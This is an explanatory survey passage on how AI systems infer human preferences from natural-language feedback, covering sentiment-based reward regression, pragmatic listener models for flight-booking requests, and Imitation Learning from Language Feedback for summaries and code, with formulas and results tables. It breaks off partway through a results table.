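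Suppose the teacher instead writes "Good job", also with a sentiment of +10, after the learner has collected two objects with feature 1 and one with feature 2. Then f is (2, 1), the divisor is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the weights become (3.33, 1.67). Feature 1 gets twice as much credit only because it occurred twice as often, and the comment contains no evidence about which objects pleased the teacher.

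The new weights predict a sentiment of 2 × 3.33 + 1.67 = 8.33. The weights (5.33, −2.33) predict the same sentiment, but under them the learner should avoid feature 2. Adding any multiple of (1, −2) to the weights leaves the prediction unchanged, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The learner is as uncertain in this direction as it was before the comment, and hearing "Good job" a hundred times after the same trajectory wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

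A different kind of comment would resolve the ambiguity. If the teacher next criticises feature 2 with a sentiment of −10, the weights become (5.45, −3.64). The learner raises its estimate for feature 1, which the teacher didn't mention, because feature 1 must now account for more of the earlier praise. The method's main attraction is that it converts all three forms of feedback into evidence about the same weights, so one comment can clear up what another left ambiguous.

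### How much trust the program gives a comment

In the actual program, comments moved the learner's estimates much further than in this example. Sumers and colleagues gave each weight an initial variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, and found by trial that a σ² of ½ worked best. With these settings, a first comment about a single kind of object moves its weight 98% of the way to the sentiment score. "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores +13, so the learner would value light-blue squares at 12.7 points, although nothing in the game is worth more than 10. Overestimating every object's value by the same proportion wouldn't change which ones the learner collects, but differences in how strongly teachers express themselves about the same thing will distort the comparison between objects.

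The program also divides f by its total, so that every comment counts equally. The counts (2, 1) become (⅔, ⅓), and f · w is then the average value of the objects instead of their total value. The learner therefore learns the same thing from "Good job" after collecting five pink squares as after collecting one.

A deeper problem is that praise may not measure reward at all. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that when people train a program by giving it numerical scores, the scores depend on how the program currently behaves. If the same is true of written praise, a teacher might write "Good job" to a learner that has stopped collecting yellow objects, even if it scored only 2 points. The regression would treat the praise as evidence that the objects the learner collected were valuable. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, under a different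 theory of teaching, feedback could be about the preferences that the learner's actions imply rather than the actions themselves.

### Three artificial learners

The literal learner follows the procedure exactly as described, so it treats a comment as neutral if VADER finds no sentiment in it. This is a weakness because teachers often wrote only "top left" or "pink circles", and clearly meant that these were good.

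The pragmatic learner adds two rules inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Speakers tend to be brief, so the learner gives a neutral comment a sentiment of +15. They also tend to mention what is relevant, so after each update the learner makes a second one, with a sentiment of −30, for all the features the comment didn't refer to. This gradually lowers the value of features that the teacher never mentions.

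These rules are shortcuts that don't calculate what else the teacher might have written, as a full model of pragmatic inference would. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) later modelled a speaker who chooses her words for their effect on the listener's rewards. The second rule also depends heavily on the game, where silence was informative because teachers had good reason to name the most valuable objects. Applied to the summary of the drug trial, the rule would count the reader's silence about the funding as a strong objection to mentioning it.

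The third learner is a small neural network. It uses the words of a message and the objects the learner collected to predict the value of each of the nine combinations of colour and shape. Nobody programmed it to recognise sentiment or forms of feedback. Most games had positive scores, so the researchers discarded many of these to stop the network from predicting positive values for everything. This left 388 episodes from 98 teachers. They made 36 versions of each episode by swapping the colours and shapes in both the game and the messages. They tested the network only on teachers and preferences that weren't in its training data.

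### How the learners did with live teachers

A learner's mistakes affect what its teacher writes next, so old messages can't fully test a learner. Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new participants through Prolific, another online recruitment service, and paired each one with one of the three programs for 10 levels. They also replayed the messages from the original human pairs to the programs. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score on each level, averaged across levels.

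In a further test, the researchers drew messages at random from the whole collection, along with the trajectories they referred to, and had the programs play 100 new levels after each message. This test shows how well a program learns from many teachers, and it let the researchers restrict the messages to a single form. The table combines the results, with group sizes from Sumers and colleagues' conference version.

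| Learner | Live teachers | Score with live teachers | Replayed messages | Random messages, all forms | Evaluative only | Descriptive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 46 | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 47 | 42.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 55 | 35.0 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| Human | 104 | 44.3 | – | – | – | – |

The pragmatic learner did best of the three programs with live teachers. Its estimated advantage over the literal learner, from a statistical model of the live and replayed games, was 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Two crude rules about what people leave unsaid therefore improved the results substantially, especially with descriptive feedback, where the gap between the two learners was 17.6 points. With imperative feedback alone, the literal learner scored only 16.7 and the pragmatic learner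 31.7. This may be because a corner contains five objects, so praise for it is as ambiguous as "Good job".

The network did about as well as the literal learner with live teachers. It did much better when its messages came from many different people, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that an individual teacher's habits can mislead it. It also misinterpreted comments such as "yellow is bad", because teachers rarely described what was bad and so it had few examples to learn from. However, it outscored both hand-built learners on evaluative feedback.

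All the programs improved from level to level, and did so faster with live teachers than with replayed messages. This supports the idea that teachers adapt to their learner, although the overall difference between live and replayed games was not statistically significant.

The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of the human learners, which Sumers and colleagues describe as near-human performance. The comparison understates the program's performance in one respect, because the human learners saw their score after each episode as well as the teacher's messages, while the programs never saw the score. Someone who collected a single yellow circle and lost 9 points would know what yellow circles were worth without reading the chat. The researchers knew that this gave people an advantage, but found that showing the score was important for keeping them engaged.

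Other differences make the human score a weak benchmark. Some human learners ignored their teachers, and the group as a whole earned less than half of the available points. Their teachers also came from a different recruitment service than the programs' teachers. The reported tests compare the programs only with one another, so they don't show that the pragmatic learner matched people.

### What the game made easy

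The programs started with a complete list of the features that could matter. A teacher could care only about colours and shapes, so inferring her preferences meant estimating nine numbers. There is no such list for what a reader of summaries might care about. If she comments on a feature that the regression leaves out, the regression can't represent it and may attribute her preference to another feature.

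The method also assumes that rewards are linear, meaning that each occurrence of a feature adds the same amount regardless of what else is present. The researchers designed the game to work this way, but rewards for summaries aren't linear. A summary must report the heart damage once, but reporting it three times doesn't make the summary three times as good.

Finally, the researchers linked words to features of the game by hand. The program found mentions of colours and corners by searching messages for listed words, such as "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet". Even the neural network relied on lists of synonyms for the colour swaps in its training data. These lists worked because the researchers had chosen colours and shapes that were easy to name. A similar list would not connect the comment "why they stopped the trial" to a sentence missing from a summary.

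Language models have since eased this last limit. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for robots and simulated cars that learns from a person's physical corrections and what the person says while making them. A language model identifies the features the person is talking about, estimates how much each feature's weight should change, and outputs a confidence level. The system then treats the estimated change as a noisy measurement, much as the 2021 program treated sentiment, and combines it with the physical correction. Abi Nader and colleagues chose this approach because they consider it infeasible to model how people produce free-form remarks. Since the estimate is a change from the machine's current weights, "slow down" can mean slower than now, which a fixed scale of praise can't express.

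The features were still fixed in advance, and real speech didn't always match them. In simulated driving, where the researchers wrote remarks to fit the features, learning from the language model's estimates alone worked nearly as well as combining them with the physical corrections. But with 15 non-expert drivers, the combined system was significantly more accurate than the estimates alone. These drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond directly to any feature.

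*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relaxes the requirement for a fixed list of features. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a new feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and drop a feature that no longer matters. The paper compares this with an earlier method that can only add features. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best, the earlier method scored 1.00 when the task required only adding a feature, but 0.59 when it required broadening an existing one. The reward is still linear, and the comment determines only which features count, while the robot learns their weights from demonstrations.

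## Inferring lasting preferences from a request: the flight-booking task of 2022

A traveller who tells an assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has picked one flight, but she may also have shown that she likes JetBlue in general. If the assistant learns what she likes, it can choose well from flights she has never seen, without needing new instructions each time. To learn this, it needs some account of why she chose those words. The sentiment regression in the object-collecting game lacked one because it predicted only how positive a message would be.

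### Turning commands into rewards

Research on household robots had already argued for learning rewards from commands. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "go to the fruit bowl". A policy that converts this command directly into movements has to produce a different route in every house, whereas a reward that is high next to a fruit bowl works in any house, and the robot can plan the route itself.

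They learned such rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain demonstrations of a task. Their version assumes that the probability of a demonstrated path τ grows exponentially with its total reward:

p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ))

This resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the person chooses among all possible paths instead of two outputs. At each training step, the program calculates how a robot would behave under the current reward. It then raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator did more often than that robot and lowers it for whatever the demonstrator did less often. A neural network computes the reward from the command and a view of the robot's surroundings, so it can also score commands and rooms that weren't in its training data.

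Fu and colleagues tested the method on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with ten demonstrations of each training task. They compared it with a policy trained to copy the best possible actions. In new houses, a robot using the learned rewards completed 36.4% of the tasks, compared with 8.5% for the copying policy. For new tasks in familiar houses, the figures were 51.9% and 19.6%.

The comparison favours the rewards, because the program that acted on them had complete knowledge of each new house and computed the best route exactly. When the robot had to find its way by trial and error using the learned rewards, it succeeded in only 8.0% of tasks in new houses. Exploration was a large part of the problem, since rewards from a network trained on the correct values did little better, at 9.2%. Extra hints towards the goal raised these figures to 14.9% and 57.5%, but computing the hints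 required the same complete knowledge of the house. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, but only for a robot that can plan with them.

Fu and colleagues also generated every command from one of two templates, "go to X" and "move X to Y", so the wording identified a goal and revealed nothing else about the speaker.

### What the choice of words adds

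Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, consider a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. She could have called it "the expensive flight", so her choice to name the airline suggests that the airline matters to her. She may still prefer cheap flights when everything else is equal. A learner that looks only at the flight might instead conclude that she likes expensive JetBlue flights.

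Their model applies Bayes' rule to a speaker who chooses her words for two purposes. Write w for her preferences, M for the flights on offer, a for one of those flights and u for what she says. The listener's belief is

p(w | u, M) ∝ p_speaker(u | w, M) · p(w)

and the speaker model, which is the likelihood that the first section said nobody can write down for comments in general, is

p_speaker(u | w, M) = α · p_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | w)

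The first term describes a speaker who only wants the right flight now. She decides which flight she wants and then finds words for it:

p_action(u | w, M) = Σₐ p_refer(u | a, M) · p_opt(a | w, M)

Here p_opt is the probability that she wants flight a. In general it rises exponentially with the flight's reward, but Lin and colleagues assumed in their experiments that she always wants the best flight. The other factor, p_refer, is the probability that she uses the words u for that flight. It is proportional to the chance that an ordinary instruction-following program, given u, would choose the flight.

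The second term, p_reward, describes a speaker who states her general preferences regardless of which flights are on offer. The number α, which Lin and colleagues call her nearsightedness, sets the balance between the two terms. If α is 1, she cares only about the current booking, and if it is 0, only about explaining what she likes.

### Two flights and two preferences

Suppose the traveller cares only about flying JetBlue or only about paying as little as possible, and the assistant treats the two as equally likely. It offers her a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta flight, and she can say "the JetBlue flight" or "the cheap flight".

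She wants the cheap JetBlue flight whichever preference she has, and both phrases identify it, so p_action is 0.5 for each phrase. Let p_reward be 0.9 for the phrase that matches her preference and 0.1 for the other. The table shows what the assistant should believe after she says "the JetBlue flight".

| Assumed speaker | Probability of the phrase if she wants JetBlue | Probability if she wants a low price | Belief that she wants JetBlue |
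|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about this booking (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Balances both purposes (α = 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Cares only about explaining (α = 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

The same three-word request supports three different conclusions, depending on what the assistant assumes about her reasons for speaking.

Next, the assistant offers an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight, and she again says "the JetBlue flight". This time her choice of flight is informative too, because a traveller who wanted a low price would have wanted the Delta flight. With α at 0.5, the probability of the phrase is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if she wants JetBlue and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if she wants a low price. The assistant's belief that she wants JetBlue rises from 70% to 98%.

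### The game and its results

To collect real requests, Lin and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One worker played a customer and received weights for eight features of a flight, such as its airline, price and number of stops. Each weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows 390,625 sets of preferences. The other worker played an assistant who couldn't see the weights.

Each game had six rounds, with three new flights in each. In the first round, the customer described the flight she wanted. In later rounds, the assistant could guess which flight she wanted, gaining 25 points if right and losing 100 if wrong, or give up 20 points to ask for another description. The customer therefore had a reason to explain her tastes as well as to identify a flight. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games. Some messages, such as "i like the flight that is $64", apply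 only to the flights on the screen. Others, such as "anything but american", state a lasting preference. "one stop that is short" partly describes a flight on the screen and partly expresses a lasting preference.

The researchers then tested each estimate of the weights that a program made on 1,000 random sets of three flights that the customer had never discussed, measuring how often it picked the best flight for her. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Their main baseline goes from language to action to reward. It identifies the flight the customer asked for, then infers which weights would make that flight the best one. This is the model with α set to 1, and it represents the approach of Fu and colleagues, in which the learner's only information about the reward comes from behaviour.

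| Program | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|
| Learns only from the flight requested (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Learns only from the description of preferences (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Learns from both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Knows two random weights exactly and nothing about the rest | 51.5% |
| Knows three random weights exactly and nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

The full model beat the baseline by 6.3 percentage points, but it beat the program that ignored the requested flight by only 1.3, so most of the improvement came from treating a request as a description of the customer's tastes. Both differences were statistically significant. The full model did slightly worse than a program that knew three of the eight weights.

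Words helped most early on, because customers tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about. Choices of flight became more useful later, because customers kept mentioning the same features while each new choice gave some information about all eight. The program would have learned more from the choices if its instruction-following component had always identified them correctly, but it picked the right flight only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the updates that followed a wrong pick, the full model's lead over the words-only program after six requests grew to 6 points.

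Lin and colleagues also tested whether the speaker model helped. Two alternative programs inferred the weights directly from the words, without calculating how likely a customer with given weights was to use those words. These programs scored 53.6% and 52.7%. Neither used the requested flight, so the fairest comparison is with the words-only program, which did reason about the speaker and scored 57.8%, 4 to 5 points higher.

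The researchers evaluated the programs on the 91 highest-scoring games, so these figures describe people who communicated unusually well. The model also applied the same α to every message. A hypothetical program that knew in each round whether to rely on the flight or the description would have scored 62.9%. That is hard to tell from the message alone. As Lin and colleagues point out, a customer who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may only be using the name to identify the flight.

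### How far ahead the speaker is thinking

The value of α is a setting, and the model doesn't explain why a speaker would look beyond the current booking. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, derive this from the speaker's goal. Their speaker is a mushroom guide advising a forager who will visit H patches and pick one mushroom in each. The guide can see only the first patch. She values an utterance at

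U(u) = U_present(u) + (H − 1) · U_future(u)

where U_present is the reward she expects the forager to get in this patch after hearing u, and U_future is the average reward in patches she can't see. The probability that she chooses an utterance rises exponentially with U. The number H is her horizon, and a long horizon means that the forager will mostly act without supervision.

The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". If a patch has no spotted red mushrooms, a forager who takes the instruction literally gains nothing from it and picks at random. A description helps in any patch where the feature occurs. In the simulations, guides used instructions when H was small and only descriptions when H was greater than 2.

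A pragmatic listener inverts this model to infer what the guide values. Sumers and colleagues found that this helps most when the guide is thinking only about the visible patch and the listener knows it. But if the listener assumes a longer horizon than the guide has, it overgeneralises and earns less reward than a listener that takes every utterance literally. For example, a guide who says "Take the spotted red mushroom" may mean only that it is better than the other two mushrooms here, but a listener that assumes the guide had ten patches in mind will conclude that spotted red mushrooms are good almost anywhere.

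Their remedy is to treat the horizon as another unknown and add up the possibilities:

p(w | u, M) ∝ Σ_H p_speaker(u | w, M, H) · p(H) · p(w)

Short-sighted guides prefer instructions, so the listener treats an instruction as evidence that the guide is talking about this patch, and a description as evidence that she means something more general. In the simulations, this listener drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the losses that come from assuming the wrong horizon.

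Those speakers were all simulated. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues tested the theory on 2,772 utterances from 99 people, who chose instructions or descriptions from menus to help tourists visiting one, two or four patches. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to tourists visiting two or four, as the theory predicts. The next table gives the average reward each listener would earn across all possible patches. A listener that always picked the best mushroom would earn 1.75.

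| Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes utterances literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the speaker is thinking of one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the speaker is thinking of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon from the utterance | 0.94 |

Every pragmatic listener beat the literal one, including those that assumed a fixed horizon. The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that was given the tourist's itinerary. People evidently didn't plan exactly as the theory predicts, even when the researchers had told them how far ahead to look.

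Compared with a literal reading, pragmatic inference raised the average reward from instructions by 0.42 but lowered the reward from descriptions by 0.07. A speaker who cares only about the listener's rewards will sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying spotted mushrooms are worth +2 when they are worth +1. The pragmatic listener allowed for this, but people nearly always told the truth, so it probably discounted accurate descriptions.

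### When the speaker model is wrong

Such an error can grow with repeated requests. Suppose the traveller wants low prices but identifies flights by airline out of habit. The cheap flight happens to be JetBlue three times in a row, and each time she says "the JetBlue flight". An assistant that assumes α is 0.5 multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3 after each request and ends up 93% sure that she prefers JetBlue. Because she names the airline out of habit, the three requests are no evidence of this, and more requests like them will only make the assistant more certain. Lin and colleagues' program has this weakness because it treats a customer's messages as independent of one another once her preferences are fixed.

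*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves the result mentioned earlier through Kaufmann and colleagues, that treating someone who is just doing a task as a teacher is a worse mistake than the reverse. The proof has two steps. First, someone who adapts her behaviour to teach a literal learner gets at least as good a result from it as someone who doesn't. Second, a literal learner is already the best possible partner for someone who isn't teaching, so a learner that expects to be taught can't do better with her.

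Milli and Dragan checked this against data from 60 people who moved through simple grid worlds, some of whom knew that a learner would see their route. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the learner that assumed people were teaching did no better than the literal learner, partly because the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. A more accurate model of people doesn't reliably fix this. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring the preferences behind it, because most of its accuracy may come from predicting behaviour that doesn't distinguish one preference from another.

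Their data were movements, but the mushroom experiment shows that with language, the literal interpretation isn't always safer. A literal listener learns nothing about the value of other mushrooms from an instruction, so its caution leads to worse choices in every later patch. With language, it is better to consider several models of the speaker, as the listener with an unknown horizon does.

Lin and colleagues supplied the missing likelihood for real, freely written requests, but they could do so only because they had assigned the customers' preferences. They trained the speaker model on messages paired with the list of weights each sender was shown, and no such list exists for real users. People may also talk differently about tastes they actually have. Because a customer could have said any number of things, the program compared each message with a fixed list of short messages from the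 training data. This is workable when everyone is discussing the same eight features of a flight, but much less so when readers can object to anything in a summary.

The model could treat "Nobody cares how many hospitals took part" as either a nearsighted request or a farsighted statement only if its features already include the number of hospitals or something like it. Like the earlier formula for instructions, it does not explain which faults a critic chooses to mention.

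Researchers were still using a flight task of this design in October 2026, with fewer features and no free-form language. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without specific training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, compared two ways to train them. A model trained to copy a Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on users' true choices. The Bayesian program had only four features to consider and was given the user's choice of flight, so it did not require a theory of why people say what they say.

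*Where and What* (2026) describes a recommendation system for open conversation that estimates the likelihood of a user's behaviour, assuming she wants a given item, as the probability that a language model would generate that behaviour. The system therefore does not need a list of possible utterances. However, the language model becomes the speaker model, and its probabilities can be wrong about a particular user in the same way that a fixed α can.

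## Rewriting outputs to fit the critique: Imitation learning from Language Feedback

The programs in the object-collecting game and the flight-booking task could only learn about features that someone had listed in advance. A large language model can read a comment without such a list. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed leaving the interpretation to the model. The model rewrites its outputs in response to critiques, then learns to imitate the rewritten versions. This appears to be the first proposal to train a large language model on comments in this way. In 2023 the same group extended the method and named it Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF).

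### One summary through the loop

In one of the 2022 examples, a woman wrote on Reddit that her boyfriend wanted her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. According to the model's first summary, she felt awkward because she didn't want to imply that she would one day become their daughter. The summary ended with the question of whether this was too soon.

The critic called the summary mostly correct but wanted it to add that the relationship had only just begun and the couple hadn't discussed a future together. The critic also wanted it to mention that the woman couldn't spend the day with her own mother, which was one reason for the invitation.

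The model then received the post, the summary and the critique, with an instruction to use the critique to write a better summary. Because a language model's output varies between attempts, the researchers could collect several refinements. One left out her mother and added advice that she should go because it would be a good opportunity to get to know his parents. Another said the couple hadn't talked about a future and that she couldn't be with her own mother. When the researchers asked for an improvement without the critique, the model copied its first summary word for word.

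Next, a program chooses among the refinements. In 2022 it used an embedding, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program picked the refinement most similar to the critique, which in this case was the one that mentioned both omissions. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, replaced the embedding with a language model that reads the post, the first summary, the critique and a refinement, and answers whether the refinement incorporates the feedback. The refinement's score is

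R = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

where p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The researchers averaged the score over five wordings of the question, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.

The last step is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Each example has the Reddit post as its input and the chosen refinement as the desired output, and leaves out the first summary and the critique. The fine-tuned model can then summarise new posts without being given a critique, and the developers can collect critiques of the new summaries and repeat the process.

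The chosen Mother's Day refinement was better than the original in the two respects the critic named, but it dropped the woman's question about whether this was too soon. The critic hadn't mentioned the question, presumably because there was nothing wrong with it. Fine-tuning still trains the model to imitate the whole refinement, including the parts the critic never considered.

### From a target distribution to ordinary fine-tuning

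Scheurer and colleagues justify the loop mathematically. Let c be the post, x₀ the first summary, f the critique and x₁ a refinement. The ideal model would produce summaries with probabilities

p\*(x₁ | c) ∝ exp(β · R(x₁ | c))

where R measures how good people would find a summary, and a larger β concentrates the probability on the best ones. Training should bring the model, π_θ, as close as possible to p\*. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

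KL(p\*, π_θ) = Σ p\*(x₁ | c) log p\*(x₁ | c) − Σ p\*(x₁ | c) log π_θ(x₁ | c)

Both sums run over all possible summaries. The first doesn't depend on θ, the model's adjustable numbers, so training only has to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ p\*(x₁ | c) log π_θ(x₁ | c)

This is ordinary supervised learning on examples drawn from p\*. But nobody can draw examples from p\*, so the researchers use importance sampling. They draw from a more convenient distribution, q, and weight each example by p\*/q to correct for the difference.

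L(θ) = −Σ q(x₁ | c) · [p\*(x₁ | c) / q(x₁ | c)] · log π_θ(x₁ | c)

The convenient distribution is the loop itself. Writing π_ψ for the model that produces the refinements,

q(x₁ | c) = Σ π_ψ(x₁ | x₀, f) · p(f | x₀) · π_θ(x₀ | c)

with the sum running over every first summary and every critique. The middle factor, p(f | x₀), is the probability that a person would write critique f about summary x₀. It closely resembles the likelihood that nobody can write down for open-ended comments. ILF doesn't need a formula for it, because asking someone for a critique draws a sample from it.

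The weights are harder to compute, since finding q for even one refinement requires summing over every summary and critique that could have led to it. Scheurer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that q is the same for every refinement, on the grounds that high-quality human feedback makes the refinements equally good. This justification is weak because q measures how likely the loop is to generate a refinement, not how good it is. The loop may generate a bland summary far more often than a precise one, and importance weights are meant to correct for that difference.

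With q constant, the weight of the i-th refinement depends only on its score:

ωᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

Suppose five refinements score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The best gets 26% of the weight if β is 1, 70% if β is 10, and more than 99.9% if β is 100. The researchers let β go to infinity, so the best refinement, x₁\*, gets all of it, and the loss for each post becomes

L(θ) ≈ −log π_θ(x₁\* | c)

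which means fine-tuning on the best refinement and discarding the others. In this limit the assumption about q does little damage, because the refinement with the highest score would get all the weight however likely or unlikely it was. However, the limit undercuts an advantage that the researchers claim for ILF over reinforcement learning, that it leads to a diverse set of good outputs. As β grows, p\* itself shrinks towards the single best summary of each post.

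A more important substitution is in R, which was supposed to measure the quality of a summary but is computed from a language model's rating of whether the summary incorporates the critique. Scheurer and colleagues reason that quality is easier to assess with the critique at hand, which is plausible for the faults the critic named. But the Mother's Day refinement could score very highly on this question, with no penalty for dropping the woman's own.

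The 2023 paper also shows that ILF can be viewed as Bayesian inference, as a 2022 paper had shown for RLHF. In this account, the developer starts with a language model and updates it on the evidence that an output is good. The update concerns which texts the model should produce. The method never calculates p(w | u, y), a belief about what the critic wants, so the Bayesian description doesn't mean that ILF has solved the inverse problem.

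### How well the models of 2022 used criticism

The loop works only if a model can follow a critique. The researchers tested this by giving models sentences with up to ten offensive words and telling them to remove up to three specific ones and change nothing else. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The version with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time, and the smaller ones less than 2%. The researchers therefore used only the largest models for summaries. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain why the proposal came when it did.

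In the 2022 experiment, two of the researchers wrote critiques of 100 summaries. GPT-3 was then fine-tuned on the refinements, and a human judge preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, which the paper describes as roughly human-level. The judge was one of the paper's authors, and the test covered only 100 posts.

The 2023 experiment was far larger. The researchers hired 31 experienced annotators, who criticised summaries of 5,000 training posts, wrote an ideal summary of each post, and chose between two further summaries. This cost about $40,000, including the evaluations. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time, which made them a harder standard to meet.

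The critiques averaged about 20 tokens, and 77% concerned coverage, meaning how well the summary included the important information. On a separate set of 500 posts, human evaluators compared the refinements with the first summaries and checked whether each refinement addressed the critic's most important point.

| Summary | Preferred to the first summary | Fixes the main point of the critique |
|---|---|---|
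| Refinement without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with the critique, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with the critique, chosen by the model | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The critique clearly helped, but about half of the improvement came from simply asking the model to try again. Even the chosen refinements missed the critic's main point in more than 40% of cases. If the training refinements were similar, much of the model's training consisted of imitating summaries that would not have satisfied their critics.

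Choosing a good refinement was a large part of the difficulty. In a separate test on 200 posts, evaluators preferred the language model's choice to a random refinement 56.0% of the time. They preferred the 2022 embedding's choice only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the embedding had worked earlier because their own critiques often described what the summary should contain, while the annotators' critiques varied much more. Similarity could mislead because the summary most similar to "Nobody cares how many hospitals took part" may well be one that still mentions the hospitals.

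A program that always picked the longest refinement did better than either, at 65.0%. The researchers treat this as a trick specific to the task, which is fair, since most critics complained of omissions and a longer summary omits less. They chose the language model because it was more general. Still, counting words worked better, which shows how little the model's judgement had captured of what people wanted.

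### Summaries after training

The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on the chosen refinements, because OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune the instruction-following version that had written them. They compared it with GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first summaries and on the annotators' ideal summaries. They also trained a reward model on the annotators' choices and used it for best-of-64 sampling, in which a model writes 64 summaries of a post and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. The table shows how often evaluators in two evaluations preferred each method's summaries to the human ones when the training used all 5,000 posts.

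| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned on first summaries | 27.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Instruction-following model with best-of-64 | – | 45.1% |
| ILF with best-of-64 | – | 50.8% |

The 50.8% result, which the paper calls human-level, depends heavily on comparisons. Best-of-64 sampling scored 45.1% without language feedback, and adding ILF raised that by 5.7 points. ILF alone scored much lower. As Scheurer and colleagues conclude, the combined result suggests that critiques and comparisons teach a model partly different things, although the combined method requires 64 attempts at every summary.

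The evidence that ILF outperforms training on human summaries is much weaker. ILF led by 2.4 points in the first evaluation, where each figure has a standard error of 1.7, and by 0.6 points in the second. Even a tie would be notable, because the human summaries were better than the refinements. One likely explanation is that text similar to a model's own is easier for it to imitate, and the refinements were more predictable to GPT-3 than the human summaries.

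The larger study did not reproduce the 2022 result of near-human summaries from 100 critiques. With 100 critiques, ILF scored 19.6%, the same as fine-tuning on the first summaries and lower than the instruction-following model without further training.

Annotators took about 62 seconds on average to make a comparison, 183 seconds to write a critique and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary. Critiques therefore saved almost no time over writing the summary outright, and each took about as long as three comparisons. Summaries are short, however, and critiques could save much more time on work that is harder to do than to criticise.

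### Repairing programs

Computer programs are an example of such work, and they need no fallible judge, since a program either passes its tests or fails. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to 974 simple Python exercises. In an example from the later journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), a program is supposed to add every other number in a list but adds all of them. The critic points this out and says to take the numbers in steps of two before adding, and the refinement does so.

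The experiment used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, to write 30 programs for each exercise. For about a third of the exercises, all 30 programs failed. For these exercises, hired programmers picked a faulty program that looked easy to correct, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and repaired it with as few changes as possible. The researchers kept 195 sets of program, critique and repair. Each set took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

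The model could barely use the critiques at first. Given a faulty program and its critique, it produced a working repair in 2.0% of attempts, compared with 0.4% when the researchers substituted a critique of another program. They therefore trained a separate copy to make repairs, using the critiques and human repairs for 44 exercises, and its success rate rose to 19%. It found at least one working repair for 61% of a further 128 exercises. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on one working repair for each of these 78 exercises.

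They tested the resulting model on 100 other exercises, without giving it any critiques. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Solutions supplied with the exercises | 22% | 63% |
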